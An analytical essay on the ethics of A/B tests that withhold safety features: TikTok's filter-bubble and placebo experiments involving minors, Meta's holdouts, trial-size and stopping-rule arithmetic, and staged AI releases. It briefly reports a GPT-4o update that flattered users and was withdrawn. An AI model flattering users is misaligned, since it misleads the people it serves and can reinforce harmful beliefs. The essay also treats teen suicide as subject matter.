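The organisations that AI agents broke into did not know anyone was running a test. Users of large platforms may not know either, because a company can put their accounts in an experiment's control group without telling them. The best-documented case is at TikTok, where a machine-learning algorithm chooses the videos each user sees.

### TikTok's filter-bubble experiment

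In the summer of 2021, the Wall Street Journal found that TikTok's algorithm could identify a new user's interests in under two hours and then show them an increasingly narrow range of videos. That December, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to prevent this narrowing, which it called filter bubbles. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups may be fine individually but "problematic if viewed in clusters".

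TikTok withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year. It did not announce this holdout, which it called a backtest. On 25 January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, to the control group. He died by suicide in February.

The experiment became public because of a 14-page internal review that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. A court sealed the review, but the journalist Olivia Carville obtained it and reported on it in August 2026. TikTok's reviewers looked at the 7,563 videos Chase saw in the last two weeks of his life, about 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules. Almost 10% did break TikTok's rules, and *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick,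 2026) identifies these as the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm.

Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the reviewers as writing that the protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". They explained that TikTok had sought "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and "core metrics".

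The review recommended that TikTok keep the control group below 1% of users and end the test after seven days, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users*. The reviewers noted that even a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. That figure implies 180 million users, so either TikTok had grown since the test began or the original control group was larger than 15 million.

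Carville writes that TikTok switched the safeguard off for the control group, while The Next Web writes that TikTok kept these users on the old version. People who lose a protection may have a stronger complaint than people who never received it. Chase entered the control group about a month after TikTok announced the tests, so he could have had the safeguard for a few weeks and then lost it, or never had it at all.

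### What one death cannot show

Chase's death doesn't show what the safeguard would have prevented, because he might have died even with it. At the national suicide rate, about 2,000 people in a random group of 15 million Americans would die by suicide in a year, whatever TikTok did. The number would probably be somewhat lower for TikTok's younger users. Some of those people would have watched many sad videos, because people in despair may seek them out and the algorithm then supplies more.

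The figure of 73% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The safeguard was nearly useless if a similar boy would have seen 70% with it on, but it could have transformed Chase's last weeks if that boy would have seen only 20%. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* concedes that users of the new version probably saw depressing material too. TikTok should have removed the 700 or so rule-breaking videos for everybody, so its ordinary moderation failed Chase as well.

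Because TikTok assigned users at random, it could find out what the safeguard did by counting how many people in each group had a feed like Chase's. If such feeds were much rarer among users with the safeguard, TikTok would know that the safeguard broke up filter bubbles, without having to establish why any particular person died. No such comparison is public, so neither TikTok nor its critics can yet show how much protection the control group missed.

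### A safety tool that allegedly did nothing

New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes another experiment, on a tool called Algo Refresh that is supposed to reset the recommendations of users who want to escape unwanted or harmful videos. The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, while they believed they had activated the tool (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). According to the lawsuit, TikTok compared them with users who had the working version to study how long people stayed on the site and how much advertising revenue they brought in.

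The lawsuit also quotes a product manager for digital well-being who objected in an internal chat. "This feature is about algorithm transparency and control," the manager wrote. "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." New York also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users it would reset them. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on these claims.

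Medical researchers use placebos because believing you have been treated can make you feel better. A button that promises a fresh start could have the same effect. But participants in a placebo trial normally know they may get the placebo, and if New York is right, TikTok's users did not. TikTok also did not need a placebo to learn whether the tool worked, because it could check whether the videos changed.

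If the allegation is true, this experiment was worse than the filter-bubble test in one respect, because the people in it had recognised a problem and asked for help. Someone who believes the feed has been reset may keep watching, like the HIV trial participants who overestimate their protection, when they could have put the phone down or deleted the app if they had known that help was unavailable. A secret placebo also gives every other user a reason to distrust the tool, because users can't tell whether their version works.

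TikTok could have asked volunteers to accept a 50% chance that the reset would start a few days late. It could also have shown a reminder about the tool to a random half of its users and compared the two halves. Anyone who wanted the tool would still have received it.

### TikTok's defence

TikTok says its 2022 filter-bubble test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports a court filing in which the company confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience". It denied that this made the platform less safe for those users. New York Attorney General Letitia James says TikTok gave them an experience it had "made less safe by design".

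The two sides use different baselines. Members of the control group were no less safe than before the test if they had never had the safeguard, but they were less safe than the other 90% if it worked. James's comparison with the other 90% is more relevant, because by then TikTok could have extended the safeguard to everyone at little extra cost. TikTok also told the public that the change was meant to "protect against" too much of certain kinds of content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that users without it were just as safe.

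### Thirteen questions from two senators

Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act, wrote on 19 August 2026 to TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, and to Adam Presser, who runs its US business. They accept that companies commonly test whether safety measures work, but object that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and that it put minors in the control group.

Their 13 questions cover most of what a review board would have wanted to know in advance. They ask for each experiment's dates, purpose and design, the number of minors in each group by age, and every metric TikTok used. They request the results and the unredacted review, the names of everyone who approved the test or knew about it, and the dates the two executives learned of it. They also ask why TikTok didn't exclude minors, whether it assessed the risks first, what evidence it had that repetitive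 content was harmful, and what it had already built or planned when it testified to the Senate in October 2021.

The senators also ask whether TikTok has ever dropped or changed a safety feature to protect engagement, and which US experiments since 2019 have withheld a protection. They ask how many users, and how many minors, have been in such experiments since 2021, and whether any such test on minors is still running.

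The senators set a deadline of 1 September. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *TikTok's safety experiment* that the request came from the people drafting the law meant to govern the company. TikTok did not respond when Carville asked about the letter, and it does not appear to have published a reply.

Two weeks after the 2023 review, Chew testified to Congress that the safety of teenagers was a core priority. In written answers to questions from Congress that May, TikTok said it didn't believe its platform had caused any user to die by suicide, and it did not mention the backtest.

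### The lawsuits

Chase's parents sued TikTok in 2023. In April 2025 a New York judge dismissed their case under Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, as Newsday reported. The judge reasoned that the parents wanted to hold TikTok liable for "a publisher's traditional editorial functions", a phrase the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *TikTok Defeats Lawsuit Over User’s Suicide*. Their appeal was still pending in August 2026.

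On that reasoning, Section 230 would probably protect the experiment, because deciding whose repetitive videos to limit is also deciding what to show people. But New York's judges disagree about how broadly the law applies. KSL's *Meta, TikTok can be sued by mother of NYC teen killed* reports that a Manhattan judge let a woman sue whose son died while riding on top of a subway train. The judge found it plausible that the platforms had done more than neutrally promote content and had targeted the users it would affect most.

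In July 2025 the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, sided with the platforms in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The case has since gone to the state's highest court, where the New York Attorney General's office filed a brief in July 2026 (*Brief for Office of the New York State Attorney General*, 2026).

James's suit against TikTok, filed in October 2024, has done better than the parents' suit. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *TikTok's Motion to Dismiss Denied by NY State Court* (2025) reports that a judge refused to dismiss it in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt ‘Faceless’ TikTok Algorithm Is Protected Speech* (2026) reports that appeal judges were also sceptical of TikTok's claim to immunity. Among other things, the state accuses TikTok of misleading the public. Section 230 is a weaker defence to that charge because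 TikTok's statements about its own safety are not content its users posted.

### Meta's holdouts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also delays some protection to measure its effect, but it publishes a short description of the practice. It says it temporarily leaves up a small subset of the posts that break its rules, compares the results with prompt enforcement, and then acts on the delayed posts. The delay lasts at most seven days, and never applies to severe violations such as images of child exploitation. Meta uses the results to learn how well enforcement reduces harmful content and where more effort would help most.

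TikTok withheld its safeguard from some users, so one teenager in the control group could go without it for months. Meta withholds its safeguards from some posts instead, which spreads the added risk over everyone who happens to see one of them. That is safer for viewers, but it doesn't help the person a post is about. If a post mocks a schoolgirl by name, she bears most of the harm, and the people whose opinion she cares about may all see it within the week. Meta gives only one example of a severe violation, so outsiders can't tell whether it would remove such a post at once.

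### The best case for holdouts

It seems perverse to blame a company more for protecting most of its users than for protecting none. A company that improves its product for 90% of users helps those people and leaves the rest with the version everyone had before. If TikTok had never built its safeguard, Chase's feed would have been no safer, and nobody could have accused the company of withholding anything.

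Companies can also learn things from holdouts that they can't easily learn in other ways. A safeguard may fail without anyone noticing. Software that looks for sad videos can miss those that use coded words, or replace a stream of sad videos with one about dieting. It may work at launch and then stop as video makers learn to evade it, in which case the company would see the difference between the two groups shrink. The safeguard might even do harm, for example by keeping a grieving teenager from seeing videos by people who have been through the same thing.

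Even measuring engagement can be justified. Someone in a large company will usually argue that a safeguard reduces engagement too much, and the company is more likely to keep the safeguard if the safety team can show that the reduction is small.

These are good reasons to have a comparison, but a smaller, shorter one that left out the users at greatest risk could have served the same purposes. The claim that nobody lost anything has the same weakness as TikTok's own defence, because the safeguard already existed and the control group went without it only so that TikTok could measure something.

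TikTok was also responsible for much of the danger, because its own algorithm chose the videos. If a car maker repaired faulty brakes in nine cars out of ten and left the tenth unrepaired to compare crash rates, it couldn't defend itself by saying that the tenth driver had the same brakes as before. TikTok can answer that its safeguard, unlike a brake repair, was not known to work. The strength of that answer depends on what TikTok was unsure about.

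### Judging the three designs

| | TikTok's filter-bubble test | Algo Refresh test (as alleged) | Meta's holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uncertainty | Effect on use of the app | Effect on use and revenue | How much enforcement reduces harmful content |
| Endpoint | Daily active users and "core metrics" | Time on the site, advertising revenue | Prevalence of harmful content |
| Minors | In the control group | In the placebo group | Meta does not say |
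| Size | 10% of US users | Thousands of users | A "small subset" of posts that break the rules |
| Duration | Up to a year | Unknown; TikTok repeated the tests | At most seven days |
| Monitoring | No known safety checks | No known safety checks | No published stopping rule |
| Disclosure | None about the control group | Users believed the tool worked | A general public description |

None of the three clearly meets the standard of equipoise. Pixel Envy argues that TikTok's 90/10 split shows the company expected the change to succeed, since companies unsure about a feature usually try it on a small group first. An optimistic company can still run a fair trial if outside experts disagree about whether the change will help, but nothing public suggests that TikTok consulted any. Experts might well have disagreed about limiting videos on fitness or breakups, but it is harder to believe that many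 would have opposed limiting suicide videos for depressed teenagers.

Meta has already decided that the posts it holds out break its rules, so it can't claim to be unsure whether they should come down. Delaying their removal by a week is defensible only if it does little harm, which is plausible for spam but much less so for threats or bullying.

TikTok's "core metrics" seem not to have been about safety. Manila Bulletin's *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* (2024) describes Kentucky's allegation that an executive approved a different TikTok feature only if it barely affected core metrics, which would be an odd condition if those metrics measured safety. But the phrase could cover many things, so TikTok may also have measured whether its safeguard made feeds less repetitive.

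Time on the app is a poor endpoint because people can disagree about whether a change in it is good. If users with the safeguard spend ten minutes less a day on TikTok, a worried parent would welcome a result that an advertising manager would count as a loss. Pixel Envy asks whether TikTok would have withdrawn the safeguard if it had hurt the company's business metrics. TikTok could have settled that question by committing in advance to judge the safeguard on users' welfare and to keep it if it worked, whatever it did to engagement.

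A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the control group was too big and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. He worked at the company during the test but didn't know about it. The Next Web reports that TikTok didn't directly address his criticisms.

TikTok could have kept minors out of the control group by giving the safeguard to every user under 18 and running the comparison on adults. The company would then have learned less about how the safeguard affected teenagers, but it could still have compared two protective versions among them. Since some children claim to be adults when they sign up, TikTok should also have kept users out of the control group if their behaviour suggested they were under 18.

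Excluding suicide videos from the test would have been at least as useful. The safeguard applied to several topics, so TikTok could have kept it on for suicide and self-harm in both groups while withholding it for less dangerous topics. Meta's exception for severe violations follows the same idea.

The seven-day limit that TikTok's reviewers proposed would have been long enough to see whether feeds became less repetitive, but probably too short to see whether people's mood improved. The company could have studied mood with volunteers who agreed to a longer test. A time limit also gives people little protection if the company keeps repeating the test on them.

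TikTok's worst failure was probably in monitoring. It reviewed Chase's account a year after his death, and only because a journalist had asked, although it already recorded every video its users watched. Many medical trials give rescue treatment to patients in the control group who get much worse. TikTok could likewise have switched the safeguard on automatically for any user whose feed passed a set limit, such as ten self-harm videos in a day. It could then have compared how many users in each group reached the limit, which would have been a good early endpoint, and learned whether the safeguard worked without leaving anyone in a filter bubble for weeks.

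Meta's page is better than TikTok's silence, but it is too vague for outsiders to judge the risk. Meta doesn't reveal how many posts it holds out, how many people see them or what it has learned. A company can publish all of that without telling anyone which posts were in the test, so disclosure wouldn't spoil the results.

### Random tests of chatbot safeguards

Koko's experiments with crisis messages show that a service can randomise a safeguard while still offering everyone some help. Makers of general-purpose chatbots can run the same kind of test, but they too are tempted to measure what users like. In April 2025, OpenAI A/B tested a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The small share of users who received it seemed to prefer it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because of the A/B results, and withdrew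 it within days.

A reminder to take a break after a long conversation would be a good candidate for a fair test. It might help someone who has lost track of time, or it might make a lonely person feel rejected at three in the morning. A company could randomly assign consenting adults to see the reminder or not, leave out anyone who has recently mentioned suicide, and ask the next day how they slept and felt. The company would learn little from session length alone, because a user who leaves sooner may have gone to bed or left upset.

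Withholding a safeguard from some chatbot users may still affect them after they receive it. When TikTok moves a user to a new version, the next videos can change at once. But a chatbot may remember months of conversation, and a user who has come to rely on it still does after the switch. The company should therefore keep checking on the control group after giving them the safeguard, especially if the test lasted more than a few days.

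Secret placebos would be even harder to defend in chatbots than in video feeds, because people other than the user may rely on the safeguard. A parent who switches on alerts about self-harm may stop checking on a child in other ways. If the company had secretly disabled that parent's alerts, the child could be in more danger than if the feature had never existed.

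## How many people a test must expose, and how to expose fewer

TikTok's own reviewers recommended a much smaller control group than the one in its filter-bubble test. A company can work out the right size before a test starts, based on how common the harm is, how much of it the safeguard is likely to prevent, and how sure the company wants to be of the answer.

### The formula

Suppose a company gives a safeguard to a random half of the users in a test and withholds it from the other half. If the harm is rare, each group needs about this many users:

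n = 7.85 × (p0 + p1) / (p0 − p1)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p0 is the share of unprotected users who suffer the harm during the test, and p1 is the share of protected users who suffer it. The 7.85 reflects how reliable the company wants the result to be.

The formula follows from how much counts vary by chance. When a harm is rare and affects people independently, the number of cases in a group typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, so a group expected to have 100 cases will often have 90 or 110. The difference between the two observed rates therefore varies around its true value, p0 − p1, with a typical error, called the standard error, of √((p0 + p1)/n).

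By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, counting errors in both directions, so they disregard any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as they expect. For that, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Setting p0 − p1 equal to 2.80 × √((p0 + p1)/n) and solving for n gives n = 7.85 × (p0 + p1)/(p0 − p1)², where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 calculated before rounding.

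Medical researchers have long planned trials this way. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* gives the same formula for vaccines, and *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* uses it for a trial in Ethiopia. Both take into account how long researchers observe people as well as how many people they observe. So observing 471,000 users for a month provides about as much information as observing 39,000 users for a year, if the risk stays constant.

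### A worked example

Suppose a harm strikes 1 in 10,000 unprotected users each month, and a safeguard halves that rate. Then p0 is 0.0001 and p1 is 0.00005, and a one-month test needs about 471,000 users in each group. The unprotected group would suffer about 47 harms, about 24 of which the safeguard would have prevented.

The number of avoidable harms is n × (p0 − p1), which simplifies to 7.85 × (p0 + p1) / (p0 − p1). If the harm were ten times rarer, the top and bottom of that fraction would both shrink tenfold. The company would need ten times as many users but should still expect about 24 avoidable harms. Only the safeguard's relative effect changes that number:

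| Share of harms the safeguard prevents | Users in each group | Avoidable harms in the unprotected group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 107,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 471,000 | 24 |
| 25% | 2.2 million | 55 |
| 10% | 14.9 million | 149 |

Tests of weak safeguards must expose the most people because small effects are hard to tell from chance. If the harm is suicide, the numbers in the last column are deaths. No review board should approve a test in which about 149 people are expected to die because they lacked the safeguard, even to prove that it prevents a tenth of suicides.

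Greater certainty also requires exposing more people. Raising power to 90% increases the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.5 and the avoidable harms from 24 to about 32. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about what AI causes, which would instead raise the multiplier to 13.3 and the avoidable harms to about 40. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. A company testing a safeguard against a rare harm should probably use that exception.

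A test can also expose too few people to be useful. With 100,000 users in each group, the company should expect only five avoidable harms, but it would have about a one in four chance of detecting the safeguard's effect. Otherwise, those people would have suffered for an inconclusive result, which someone at the company might mistake for proof that the safeguard does nothing. Wilder and Zhou recommend small, closely monitored pilots for finding practical problems, but warn that pilot data usually can't show whether something works.

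The company can reduce the number of avoidable harms by making the protected group larger than the unprotected one. With nine protected users for each unprotected one, p1 in the sum becomes p1/9, because chance matters less in a larger group. The test then needs about 331,000 unprotected users, with about 17 avoidable harms. A higher ratio barely helps, since even an unlimited number of protected users would only reduce the avoidable harms to about 16. But at nine to one, the protected group has almost three million people, and if the safeguard turns out to be harmful, it will harm many more of them than it would with equal groups.

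At the same invented rates, an unprotected group of 15 million would suffer about 750 avoidable harms a month. That figure illustrates the scale and is not an estimate for TikTok, because nobody has published how often filter bubbles cause serious harm or how much of it TikTok's safeguard prevented. A company with a weaker safeguard could justify leaving a larger group unprotected, because detecting a 10% reduction in serious harm would take about 8.6 million unprotected users for a month, even with nine protected users for every unprotected one. But only a company that is counting serious harms can use this justification, and nothing public suggests that TikTok was counting them.

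### How common are the harms?

A company needs a real figure for p0, but the best published numbers for chatbots don't measure it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The smallest of these shares was over half a million people at the time.

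A company might be tempted to use these figures as an endpoint, although they don't measure how many people went on to hurt themselves. If 0.15% of users express suicidal intent each week, a one-week test with about 31,000 users in each group could detect a halving of that rate. But a safeguard could pass this test just by making people afraid to mention suicide.

Measurement errors can be as serious a problem as a bad endpoint. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably, because dangerous conversations are so rare and its software has to flag some harmless ones to catch most of them.

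Such mistakes make a trial more dangerous. Suppose the company in the worked example counts harms with software that also wrongly flags one user in 1,000 in each group. The false cases make the real difference harder to detect, so the company needs about 6.8 million users per group instead of 471,000. The unprotected group would then suffer about 338 avoidable harms instead of 24. Paying clinicians to check every flagged case before it counts would avoid most of this increase, though the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

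### Checking the results early

A company can look at a test's results before the planned end. But if it checks five times and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% significance threshold, it will report an effect in about 14% of tests where none exists, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. A proper stopping rule uses a stricter threshold.

One common rule, the O'Brien-Fleming method, requires very strong evidence to stop a test at early checks and less at later ones. In the worked example, with equal groups and one check halfway, the company should expect about 35 harms by then. It would stop if at least 26 of the 35 were in the unprotected group. If the safeguard halves the harm, that would happen only about one time in five, so the check would prevent just two or three harms on average. If the safeguard were much better than expected and prevented 90%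 of the harm, the test would nearly always stop halfway, sparing about 21 people.

A company that stops a test early will probably overestimate how well its safeguard works, because tests tend to stop when luck has made the effect look bigger than it is. The company also collects less evidence about side effects that take time to appear.

Some methods let companies check a test's results continuously instead of at fixed points, which suits software because data arrive all day. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which draws on experiments at Amazon, says that online retailers run tens of thousands of tests a year and should end a harmful one early to protect customers. Companies that can do this for a shopping page can also do it when testing responses to people in crisis.

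An ordinary stopping rule can miss harm to a minority. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated a trial with 2,000 participants in which the treatment badly harmed 10% of them and had no effect on the rest. An O'Brien-Fleming check halfway through stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, because the unharmed majority diluted the average effect. A chatbot safeguard could easily harm a minority too, for example by driving away users with psychosis while helping most others.

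Adam and colleagues propose a method that uses each participant's characteristics to estimate how likely the treatment is to harm them, and gives more weight to the results of those at risk. In large enough samples, it stops tests more often when a treatment harms a minority, without stopping many more tests of harmless treatments. It can work only if the company has recorded something that distinguishes the people at risk, which for a chatbot may mean sensitive information about their mental health. If the company already suspects that a particular group is in danger, it can check that group's results separately and stop the test for that group alone if they show harm.

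### Who should see the results

The people who built a safeguard want it to succeed, so someone else should apply the stopping rule. In medicine, this is often the job of a data monitoring committee. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). US drug regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Users in a typical A/B test haven't given meaningful consent either, so a test of a safeguard against serious harm should also have a committee.

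A committee should need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees* reports that the FDA's non-binding draft, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes this as the usual practice. If a drug trial stops too soon for benefit, doctors may adopt a drug that doesn't work. But when a company withholds an existing safeguard, evidence that the safeguard works is also evidence that the control group is suffering without it. A committee should therefore need less evidence to stop for benefit than it would in a trial of a new drug, particularly if the company can extend the safeguard to everyone at once.

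A committee can cause delay, and it has to see confidential data. It only makes recommendations, which a company could ignore, but the company could promise in advance to publish any recommendation it rejects, along with its reasons. A committee that meets every three months would be useless for a test that lasts a week, so its members would have to agree on the stopping rule beforehand and let software pause the test when the results cross the threshold.

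### Measuring something milder

A company can expose far fewer people to serious harm by measuring something more common and less harmful. In October 2026, Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported OpenAI's figure that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. If a break reminder halved a rate of 2%, a test with about 2,400 users in each group could detect the effect. The control group would have about 24 long conversations that the reminder would have prevented. At the invented rate for serious harm, a control group this size would have about a one in nine chance of even one avoidable case.

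The company still needs a comparison group, however mild the endpoint. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers' conversations in which a break reminder appeared paused or ended within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. OpenAI took this as a sign that its measures were working. But many of those teenagers might have stopped anyway, and the figure alone can't show how many. If 40% would have stopped without the reminder and 50% stop with it, about 385 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference. (For outcomes this common, the formula needs p × (1 − p) in place of each p in the sum.)

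Milder endpoints can also be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. But when American researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, and the researchers stopped those treatments early. Similarly, a break reminder could shorten conversations but leave a lonely teenager worse off.

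Wilder and Zhou therefore ask researchers who rely on data a platform already collects to explain how that data relates to people's welfare, or to collect better data. A company could also survey people some months after its short trial, when everyone would have the reminder.

### Protecting everyone sooner

A company that intends to give everyone the safeguard can introduce it in random order. For example, it could randomly divide its users into four waves and switch on the safeguard for one wave each week. Until the last wave gets it, the company can compare users who have the safeguard with those still waiting. Nobody waits more than three weeks longer than the first wave.

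This makes the burden fairer but not necessarily smaller. The company still needs enough cases among unprotected people to see a difference, so it should expect at least as many avoidable harms as in a test with the best mix of groups. Once the last wave has joined, the company also has no unprotected group left for comparison, so it can't measure effects that take months to appear. The method is most attractive when engineers would have introduced the safeguard gradually anyway, because then the people who wait lose nothing because of the experiment.

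Another option is to compare two safeguards, so that nobody goes unprotected. *Protocol, rationale and design of BE-PEOPLE* describes a leprosy trial in the Comoros that gave the comparison group the antibiotic rifampicin and the other group both rifampicin and bedaquiline. The researchers calculated that they needed 75,152 people to show that adding bedaquiline halved a risk of 3.3 cases per 1,000 over three years. *Protocol, rationale and design of PEOPLE* describes an earlier trial in the Comoros and Madagascar that planned for about 36,000 people in each of four groups, one of which received no preventive drug.

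That is about twice what the simple formula gives at the same 90% power, because the researchers randomised whole villages. People in the same village are similar and can infect one another, so each extra villager adds less information than someone from elsewhere would. A social media company would face a similar increase if it had to randomise groups of friends, for instance because users share harmful videos with one another.

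Comparing two safeguards can also cause more total harm than testing one against no protection. In the worked example, suppose the old safeguard prevents 40% of harms and the new one 50%. The company would need about 8.6 million users in each group, and the group with the old safeguard would suffer about 86 harms that the new one would have prevented, compared with 24 in the test with an unprotected group. But the extra risk to each person is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, and everyone has a safeguard that competent experts might have chosen. Anyone who thinks each participant is owed decent care will therefore prefer to compare the two safeguards, and when the harm is grave, they have a better case than a company that would leave one group unprotected to reduce total harms.

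### Leaving out the people at greatest risk

Excluding the most vulnerable users may not reduce the number of avoidable harms in a test, because the test then needs more people. Suppose that 1% of users suffer half of all the harms. If the company leaves them out, the average risk falls by about half, so the test needs about twice as many people to reach the same certainty. The safeguard's relative effect hasn't changed, so about 24 avoidable harms still occur during the test.

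Excluding vulnerable users from the test does protect them as individuals. In this example, going without the safeguard for a month would add a 1 in 400 chance of harm for a vulnerable user, compared with about 1 in 40,000 for anyone else. Few people would think it fair to impose the larger risk on someone who hadn't agreed to it. But if the company excludes these users, it doesn't learn how the safeguard affects the people who need it most.

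The company could study those users separately, with their consent. Their risk is so high that about 9,400 in each group would be enough to detect a halving of it, and clinicians could monitor a trial of that size much more closely than one with a million users. But 24 avoidable harms would still occur if half of the volunteers went unprotected and nobody intervened. The company should therefore offer help to everyone, compare two forms of it, and measure an early warning sign instead of the injury itself.

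### Counting the safeguard's own harms

A safeguard can also hurt the people it covers, but all these calculations count only harm to unprotected users. If the safeguard in the worked example wrongly interrupts 1% of its users each month, it will raise about 4,700 false alarms in a group of 471,000 while preventing 24 harms. About 200 false alarms for each harm prevented would be well worth it if the safeguard only displayed a phone number, but it might do more harm than good if it notified a parent or sent the police each time.

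Suppose one false alarm in 500 leads to a harm as serious as the one the safeguard is meant to prevent, such as violence from a parent who learns a child's secret. The protected group would then suffer about nine new harms, and the net benefit would drop from 24 to 14. A company that counted only the original harm would miss the new ones, so the endpoint should include every serious harm in both groups, whatever its cause. To detect the smaller net benefit, the company would need about 1.5 million users in each group and should expect about 44 avoidable harms in the control group.

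Lowering the threshold at which a safeguard acts will catch more harmful content but also block more harmless conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that some harmful content got through because the company's software had underestimated how serious it was, and that the company was tuning its thresholds. Before lowering a threshold for everyone, a company could test two thresholds on separate groups of users and ask both groups whether the chatbot had refused them something they needed.

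OpenAI made a limited check of this kind when it tested summaries that help ChatGPT recognise danger building up over time. It found that replies in everyday chats stayed broadly comparable and that users had no meaningful preference between the versions with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about the typical user, but if a safeguard badly misjudges one person in 10,000, an average over everyday chats will hide it. The company will have to look for those people as carefully as for the ones the safeguard was meant to protect.

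## Releasing a system in stages as an experiment

Some harms are too rare or too slow to show up in a test of any sensible size, so companies also look for them while releasing a system in stages. A company first gives the new system to a small group, such as its own staff or a few customers, and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. If something goes wrong, it can pause the release, repair the system or withdraw it. Drug makers also start with a few dozen volunteers and work up to thousands of patients, but they need a regulator's approval to sell a drug, while an AI company usually decides for itself whether to release a system.

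### When a staged release is an experiment

Companies also stage releases for reasons unrelated to safety. VKTR reported that when Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, subscribers could use it at no extra cost for two weeks and then needed credits. Those phases concerned price and did not test whether the model was safe.

A staged release becomes an experiment when the company has a question, a planned comparison and a rule for continuing or reversing the release. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember months of conversation, but worries that this will strengthen users' false beliefs. It could give the memory feature to a few thousand consenting adults and compare them after three months with people still on the waiting list. It would decide beforehand how large a difference would make it switch the feature off, because otherwise its staff would be arguing about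 what the results mean as the launch date approached.

Some philosophers doubt that a release with such loose controls works like a scientific experiment. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a set of papers on experiments with new technology, reports Peter Kroes's argument that control loses its usual meaning in a system made up of people and machines. Viola Schiaffonati describes a weaker kind of control, in which engineers stop trying to foresee everything and exercise control after the technology has entered society. This is useful only if they can still control the technology at that point. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* adds that the word "experiment" implies that someone can cancel it or that people can leave it. Chatbot users often can't leave, because the company replaces the old version for everyone.

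### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience operating it (*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, 2015). Google Glass was experimental by this definition, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only some respects. After fifty years, nuclear power is no longer experimental in some ways, but storing its waste for 10,000 years still is. By the same reasoning, people may have enough experience using a chatbot to find recipes, while its use as a companion for lonely people is still experimental.

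Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction, which has limits and can draw attention to dramatic but unlikely dangers, such as tiny self-replicating robots that consume the planet. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually and correct it along the way. He takes this idea partly from Karl Popper, who wanted social reform to proceed by small experiments.

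Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, thought informed consent could justify such experiments. Van de Poel disagrees because nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect, and if each of them had to agree, one person could block something that benefited millions. The information people would need may also not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf, but if the group had to be unanimous, one member could still block the technology, and a majority vote hardly counts as consent.

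This argument is convincing for collective risks, such as a reactor meltdown or an AI that helps criminals break into banks. It is much weaker for a chatbot that may flatter its users into delusions, because most of that risk falls on people with accounts, and the company can ask them for consent.

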